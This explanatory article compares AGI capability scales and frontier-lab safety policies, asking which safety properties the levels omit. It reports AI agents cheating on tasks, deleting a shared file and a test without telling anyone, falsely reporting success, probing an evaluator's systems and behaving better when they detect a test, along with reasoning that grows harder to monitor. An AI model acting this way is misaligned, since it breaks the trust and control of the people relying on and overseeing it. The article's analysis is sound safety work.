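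The profile belongs to a particular deployment as much as to a model, because adding tools, memory or access to a payment system can change it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for reassessing it regularly. A system card that a developer publishes on release day can't cover every product that other companies later build. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy, the top of the autonomy scale, undesirable unless the agent is contained, robustly aligned with what people want and significantly limited in its abilities.

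### Autonomy as a consequence or a choice

Morris and colleagues also left autonomy out of their grid and put it in a separate table. For each level of autonomy, the table lists the level of ability that would probably make it practical and examples of the risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Abilities that probably unlock it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Those that exist already |
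| 1: Tool | Competent narrow AI | Loss of human skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

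In this scheme, greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. A school might choose level 0 for an exam however good the available models are. Greater ability can also increase some risks while reducing others. Expert AGI would bring job losses but would probably make fewer mistakes than less capable systems.

The last row is harder to accept. It introduces misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its operators didn't intend, only when AI is fully autonomous and probably Exceptional. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated, which suggests that milder forms of misalignment arrive much sooner. The definition of level 5 also assumes that the system will act in an aligned way without constant oversight and know when to consult people, so a very able agent that ran unsupervised and ignored its users' wishes would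 fit the level's name but not its definition.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from ability more sharply, since in their view even a weak agent can run alone on simple jobs. Their full scale has five levels, each named after the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
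3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences but can't directly take control.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

This description is more useful to a customer than "agent" on OpenAI's scale, because it specifies what the customer will be able to stop. The customer may not stop it, however. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will agree to everything, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom.

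They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, tools and setting, so a developer who gave a certified document editor the power to change a database would have to renew the certificate.

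The proposed test starts by letting the agent work alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks with more and more help from a user until it reaches that rate, and the help it needed determines its level. For example, an agent might succeed on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with a user approving its actions and 95% with a user advising it. It would be at level 5 if the required rate were 60%, level 4 if it were 80% and level 3 if it were 90%. Someone has to choose that rate, just as someone has to choose what percentage counts as "most" in the DeepMind grid.

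The test still partly measures ability. An agent that fails when working alone because it is incompetent could be placed at the same level as one that stops because its developer built it to wait for approval, although the two are very different for safety. A certificate meant to describe a design decision would need extra evidence, such as whether the agent still waits for approval when it could finish without it.

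Feng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to company safety policies, some of which set thresholds based on whether an agent can complete a task on its own. For example, one agent might earn money without help, while another needs a user to click "approve" once. Only the first would meet the threshold, but the two pose much the same risk if a user is willing to give that approval.

### Who writes the scale, and who can change it?

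With so many definitions available, someone who wants to declare or deny that AGI has arrived can pick a suitable one. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to judge the definitions themselves. The question is whether independent people could use a definition to settle if a given system qualifies, and five criteria each receive a mark of high, partial or low. These are the marks for three of the definitions:

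| Criterion | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | A Definition of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test whose result others could reproduce | Partial | Partial | High |
| Breadth across different domains as a requirement | Partial | High | High |
| A clear position on whether autonomy is necessary | Partial | High | Partial |
| A precise standard or comparison group | Partial | Partial | High |
| A rule that keeps its meaning over time | Partial | Partial | Partial |

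Aguilera Briones deliberately gives no total score and adds an unscored audit. The audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has qualified, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can revise the rules.

Levels of AGI looks weaker in the audit than in the table. Google DeepMind wrote the scale and has an interest in how its own systems rank. The choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any future revisions all remain tied to the company, with no outside verification or appeal. Aguilera Briones compares such arrangements to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect however good its technical content. In the audit, this arrangement doesn't count as evidence of bias. An interested author can still write a sound definition, and DeepMind placed its own chatbot at the same low level as ChatGPT.

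The power to revise a scale can matter as much as the power to write it. Morris and colleagues have already renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". This did no harm, because they disclosed it in a footnote and kept the 99th-percentile requirement. If they instead lowered the threshold for "most" from nine tasks in ten to six in ten, the imaginary model with the uneven scores would move from Emerging to Expert. Aguilera Briones found no established procedure that would govern such a change. A rule is stable, by that paper's test, if revisions carry version numbers, apply only to future results and leave old results interpretable.

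Some of the marks are open to dispute. *Levels of AGI* gets "high" for breadth on the grounds that nobody can adjust its structure when applying it, yet it doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them is required. Under Aguilera Briones's written criteria, that sounds more like "partial". *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for reproducibility, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different people could grade the same system differently. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned every mark alone, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether a second rater would agree.

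## Which safety properties do capability levels leave out?

Even if independent testers could agree on a system's level, a hospital deciding whether to let it rebook patients' appointments would need to know more. At least seven other properties could affect the decision:

- Deception: whether the system misleads people.
- Cheating: whether it takes shortcuts that the task doesn't allow.
- Test awareness: whether it can tell a test from real use, which might lead it to behave differently.
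- Ease of monitoring: how well people can follow what it is doing and why.
- Reliability: how consistently it gets the same kind of task right.
- Acting beyond instructions: whether it does things that nobody authorised.
- Response to correction: whether it changes course when people tell it to.

In the table below, "named" means that a level's definition or its list of risks mentions the property. "Implied" means that a broader term covers the property, or that a system could hardly fit the definition without it.

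| Property | AGI in OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's five levels | DeepMind's performance grid | DeepMind's autonomy table | *A Definition of AGI* | Feng and colleagues' user roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Cheating | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Test awareness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
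| Ease of monitoring | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Reliability | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Acting beyond instructions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| Response to correction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |

No property is marked "named", and some of the "implied" marks are generous. OpenAI's level 5, "AI that can do the work of an organization", implies some reliability, because an organization that often made basic errors would struggle to survive. The short wording of level 3 is only "systems that can take actions", which an agent satisfies even if it takes the wrong ones.

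DeepMind's autonomy table gets three of its marks from the word "misalignment", which it lists among the risks of the highest level. The word is broad enough to cover deception, cheating and unauthorised actions, but a reader would have to know that already. Feng and colleagues describe what the user can do, such as read the activity logs or press an off-switch, but they don't rate how informative the logs are or how readily the agent yields to the user.

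### Did the early scales mention autonomy?

When OpenAI's levels became public in 2024, Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google DeepMind's mentioned the possibility of AI systems that can act "on their own initiative without human direction". This is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but the paper that defines them also has a table of autonomy levels, which ends with a fully autonomous "Agent".

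The remark is more accurate for OpenAI's levels. A level 3 agent may work for several days, but a user gave it the job, so it still has human direction.

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) argues that DeepMind's table describes how people choose to deploy a system, not how far the system directs itself. Presgraves proposes measuring self-direction by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event and seeing whether the system still does anything. Claude Code scored 2.29 out of 5 while working on a task and 0.57 while idle, and everything it did while idle came from schedules that users had set. These scores are rough because Presgraves was the only rater, judged five of the six systems from documentation and had built the sixth, which scored highest.

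A scale can also include a property without establishing whether more of it is good. On Presgraves's scale, a system can reach level 4 by starting work, without instruction, on a problem the user hasn't noticed. A level 5 system revises its own goals. A hospital might see either behavior as a reason to switch the system off.

### The best case and every case

The scales come closer to covering reliability than any other safety property, but their levels often describe a system's best performance. For example, a single lucky invention might satisfy OpenAI's level 4.

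*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between models' best-case performance and consistent success. The team works at Google and includes Burnell, the first author of DeepMind's ten-faculty framework. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models tried every question six times, without tools.

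For each family, the best-case score is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, four at each question. The strict score is the chance that all 16 are correct. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model that succeeds five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% on a single try, but its strict score for that question is only 5/15, or one third. The family's score multiplies the results for its four questions. One slip in 24 attempts is therefore enough to bring a family down from 100% to 33%.

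The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% in the best case. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a strict score of 18.6% but a best-case score of 98.8%, which on its own would make it look nearly equal to Astra.

A model's reliability can also depend on its settings. When GPT-6.2 Astra used less reasoning, its strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while its best-case score stayed at 100%. A customer who chose the lower setting would get a less reliable system, although its capability level might not change.

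Repetition alone explains some of the gap. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so the scores don't describe everyday use. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, but the team didn't test whether they could do it 16 times in a row, so a person might not beat the best model on that measure.

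When people run an automated task thousands of times, small differences in accuracy become large differences in the number of mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Extra reasoning won't necessarily close such gaps, since errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

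### How often do capable models cheat?

A model that cheats at a task may appear to succeed, unlike an unreliable model, which fails. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when working as agents on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

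Gray Swan calculates how often each model cheats in each scenario, then averages those rates across the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, averaged 8.0%.

At cheating rates of 0.8% and 8.0%, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 of 1,000 similar tasks on average, and Gemini 4 Neon on about 80. The user wouldn't know which tasks were affected, so someone might have to check all 1,000. If cheating is independent across tasks, the chance of a model cheating at least once in a project of ten such tasks is 8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 57% for Gemini 4 Neon.

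These estimates assume that the user's work resembles Gray Swan's mixture of scenarios. A model could average 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work was all like that one scenario should expect about 200 cases of cheating in 1,000 tasks, not 8. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12 to 78 cases in 1,000 tasks. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

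Seven of the models that both teams tested show how cheating compares with accuracy and reliability:

| Model | Correct on a single try (Kelly and colleagues) | Strict score (Kelly and colleagues) | Runs with cheating (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
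| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

The more accurate models in this group mostly cheat less, but accuracy is a poor guide to how much a particular model cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are one percentage point apart in accuracy, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of ten. Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly less accurate than Gemini 4 Hydrogen but cheats less than a quarter as often.

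Knowing a model's developer may be more useful than knowing its capability level for predicting how often it cheats, since OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and it thinks a developer's training methods strongly affect how often a model cheats.

### Do models stop when told to?

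There is less evidence on how models respond to correction, but one experiment comes close to testing it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The first set didn't mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and the third listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

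The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the first set of instructions to 8.5% under the strictest. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more in response to the warnings. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. The experiment tested only instructions given before a task, so it can't show whether a model would stop halfway through if someone objected.

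A model went well outside its task during a cybersecurity test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and AISI has since strengthened its defences. A capability scale might rank such persistence highly, because finding a route like that takes skill.

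### Honesty and test awareness

People who can't watch everything a model does might ask it what it did, but AISI found such answers unreliable. When asked about their attempted cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The other answers don't all count as deception, because some may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules.

False reports occur outside tests too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that around 2% included a severe misrepresentation of success. In one example, an agent that had to update a set of software tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. The 2% figure covers all sessions together, so it doesn't show whether more capable agents mislead their users more or less often.

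*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on test awareness that compares a newer model with an older one. Both models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is also the more capable model, scoring 93.4% on a single try in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, compared with 85.7% for Fable 5.1.

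If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, and can recognise a test without a line telling it so, its published rate of cheating will understate how often it cheats outside tests. Greater capability could then make a model look safer than it is. But two models from one company are too few to establish a general pattern. The work took peralice a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

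The same experiments also found apparent deception. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat so rarely that peralice at first suspected the automated graders of raising false alarms, but the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Its overall cheating rate on these tasks was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan gave both models 4.1%, so one published rate isn't enough to determine how much a model cheats, or which of two models cheats more.

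### A more capable model that is harder to monitor

If a model's own reports are unreliable, a developer can try to read its reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another AI system can check those steps for signs of cheating. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in those steps. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

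OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Axios reported. OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious but said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that more capable models can solve hard problems with less written reasoning, and sometimes none, which leaves people less to check. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". He added that OpenAI would hold back from scaling up its models if monitoring became too weak.

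Another safety property improved at the same launch. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of tests, compared with 48% for its predecessor, which was tested without safeguards. The comparison might have looked different with the predecessor's safeguards on. Taken at face value, the figures mean that Astra followed its limits better, though it was harder to check. Someone who heard only that OpenAI's president thought the company had reached AGI would have learned neither fact.

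### Should a capability scale cover risk?

A defender of capability scales could argue that they aren't meant to measure these safety properties. A haulage firm needs to know how much a lorry can carry and whether its brakes work, but it would want the two reported separately. If an inspector lowered the load rating of lorries with bad brakes, a driver who saw a low rating wouldn't know whether to carry less or get the brakes repaired.

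If a company took one level off any AI system that deceived its users, a system at level 3 could be an honest agent or a deceptive innovator lowered from level 4. A customer might avoid both, even though only the second was dangerous. A government worried about theft needs to know what a stolen model could do if the thieves removed its safeguards, and the lower level would hide that.

Ability and behaviour can also change separately. If AISI is right about training methods, a developer might train a model to cheat less without making it better or worse at programming. A level that combined ability and behaviour would then go up, and customers might think the model had become better at programming.

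Companies can publish the missing information elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on what it calls "blocker deception", and some company safety policies track a few of the seven properties.

This defence works well for deception, test awareness and ease of monitoring, which people can rate separately from ability, but less well for reliability. If having a capability requires reliable success, as in the philosophical account mentioned earlier, a level reached with one success in 16 attempts overstates the system's ability, even leaving safety aside.

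Cheating is also hard to leave out of capability levels, because it can distort the tests that determine a system's level. When Kouremetis gave the models no warning about cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. If a level required a score of 40%, an average model would appear to reach it but would fall well short on legitimate passes alone. The people who run a capability scale need to find out whether a model cheated on their tests, though they may not need to measure how often it cheats in general.

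The other omissions do little harm as long as readers treat a level as a description of ability. A chemist who tests every compound a model suggests, for example, loses only some time if the model exaggerates. The omissions become harmful when someone takes the level as a summary of how safe a system is or how ready it is for use. OpenAI made that mistake easier in 2024, if Bloomberg was right that the levels were partly meant to help people understand the company's thinking about safety.

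Suppose the hospital lets any agent at level 3 or above rebook appointments without supervision. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both qualify under OpenAI's short description of level 3, since both can take actions. If the work gave them as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, the hospital could expect about 8 cases of cheating per 1,000 tasks from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

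## What do the levels in company safety policies measure?

The levels in company safety policies also rank ability, but only the ability to cause a few kinds of severe harm, and reaching one commits the company to added safeguards or review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles biological weapons in five steps:

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks one closely only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
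2. It describes an ability that would make the danger worse. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
3. It tests for that ability. Automated tests have a warning score that OpenAI fixes in advance. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments, check what the automated tests seem to show.
4. Designated people decide. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.
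5. Safeguards follow. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft while developing it and against misuse before releasing it.

The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score above the warning line isn't decisive by itself. The threshold works more like a medical diagnosis, in which a test result is one piece of evidence, than like the 85% pass mark for ARC-AGI.

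OpenAI runs these tests with the best available tools on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to draw that ability out. A level therefore describes what a person could do with the model without its safeguards, not how the released product behaves. Two models at High could differ greatly in how often they cheat or mislead their users.

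### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI applies the two levels separately to three dangers, so a model can be Critical for one and below High for another.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help |
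| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

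OpenAI's policy requires security controls for a model that reaches High for any of the three dangers. It requires nothing else for self-improvement, but a model that is High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff can use it on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical for any danger, the policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

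OpenAI puts deception and most forms of autonomy in a separate list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting levels. One category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. Another is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. The list also includes sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", a category that covers deception and counts a model's propensity as well as its ability.

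Some of these categories can still lead to duties. If a model is already High or Critical for one of the three main dangers, OpenAI plans to require safeguards that would work even if the model were deceptive, and a report on safeguards against misalignment if it has long-range autonomy. Whatever the model's level, OpenAI would adjust its tests for a model that sandbagged, or assume a cautiously high result, and would strengthen safeguards for a model that could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The framework would still require no extra safeguards for a scheduling agent that lied about its work but couldn't help with weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

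Even the main levels are open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, calls the High level for cyberattacks vague and points out that AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. The commentary also describes the Critical level as extremely high. OpenAI placed a model at that level less than 17 months after publishing the definition.

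### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep its current "ASL-3" protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
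| New types of chemical and biological weapons: AI replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't do so |
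| Automated research: AI replaces or dramatically speeds up large teams of top researchers | Research better security, log and monitor AI development, assess the models' behaviour and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and ASL-3 now refers to protections that Anthropic already has in place. They include security measures against theft of the model and automated filters that block dangerous requests.

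The threshold for misaligned AI depends on both what a model can do and what people let it do. A model crosses it only if it has a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge, and people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be below the threshold when it drafts emails and above it when it helps an AI company train its successor. What people let a model do is close to the "efficacy" that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate separately from ability.

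Deception and autonomy both count towards an Anthropic threshold, but that threshold only commits the company to disclosure. Providing evidence that models don't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage is only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic's automated AI R&D threshold is the only one of the four that includes a number. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution, and further acceleration is likely.

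Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

Progress multiplies from year to year, so the threshold is an 81-fold improvement, not an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's output wouldn't necessarily be enough, because doubling research effort doesn't always double the pace of progress.

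The July revision also clarified that Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if the tools make a dramatic difference. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace could simply continue. The threshold alone therefore doesn't show how much AI contributes to Anthropic's research.

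### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for AI research and for harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means misusing a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a scale that could cause severe harm.

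Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a level. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. For advanced AI research abilities, it also does this review before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind covers deception in a separate approach to misalignment, which it calls exploratory. There, it assesses whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control in secret.

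The table below compares the three policies. "Safeguards" means that reaching a threshold calls for protections or a safety review.

| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Study, with stronger safeguards as a potential response | No threshold | Safeguards |
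| Cyberattacks | Safeguards | No threshold | Safeguards |
| AI research | Safeguards | Safeguards and reports | Safeguards |
| Manipulation of people | Handled elsewhere | No threshold | Safeguards |
| Autonomy | Study, with duties for some models | Part of the misalignment threshold | No separate threshold |
| Deception | Study, with duties for some models | Part of the misalignment threshold, with a duty to report | Exploratory |

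All three companies tie safeguards to a model's abilities in biological weapons and AI research, but they differ on many other abilities. For example, if an Anthropic model became as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's best model, that skill alone wouldn't cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic could still restrict the model under its other rules.

### How dangers move in and out

A company can drop its threshold for a dangerous capability because it reclassifies that capability, even if models are getting better at it. Before April 2025, OpenAI tracked a category called "Model Autonomy", which it then split into three. It kept levels for AI self-improvement but made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research topics. OpenAI said it understood how self-improvement could lead to severe harm well enough to track it, but that its account of the other two wasn't yet mature.

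OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, because it couldn't fully study them without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, which is much the same danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations, does list harmful manipulation and loss of control.

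OpenAI's criteria help explain why deception is hard to move into the binding part of a safety policy. A danger must be measurable before it can have levels, which is sensible if crossing a level would stop a release. But deception is hardest to measure in the models that are best at it, so a serious danger could stay on the research list because the tests are poor.

Anthropic had already changed autonomous replication in October 2024 from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the level it first chose wasn't dangerous enough to require ASL-3 protections. By May 2025, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours.

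A larger change came in February 2026. Before then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each threshold had its own required safeguards. For example, a model that could help people with basic technical training make weapons needed ASL-3 protections, and one that could dramatically speed up AI research needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by governments. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

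Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment and stopped using safety levels to define future requirements. Anthropic abandoned ASL-4 before fully specifying it. It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about its models, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for abilities that don't exist yet.

Anthropic made the change mainly because of competition. If it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Without such a lead, it may proceed even if the industry as a whole is taking risks that Anthropic considers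 too high, though it would have to acknowledge those risks.

Two new documents partly replace the old commitment. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that the company uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic will publish its progress toward these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

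Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assessed the change for the research organisation GovAI, though the views are their own. At first they reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without being as transparent. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. On balance, they preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

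Their remaining objection was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic had to get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a model past the automated research threshold and was heavily redacted. A revision in April 2026 partly met this objection by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review at any time. The July version loosened the requirement to share reports internally. Anthropic must now share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular security clearance.

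Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a reader who knew that a model had crossed a threshold could look up many of the safeguards the company had promised. Under version 3.4, the reader has to study the Risk Report and decide whether its argument is convincing. The change lets Anthropic describe a danger that doesn't fit any level, but it also makes a broken promise harder to identify.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

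GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical on any of OpenAI's scales. Before that, the company's models had quickly become better at hacking. On a security exercise in which players break into systems to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI released its first model with High safeguards for cyberattacks in February 2026.

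On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

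Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-defended browser and operating system. It created a web page file that could run commands on a computer when someone opened it in the browser, and separately found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of the operating system.

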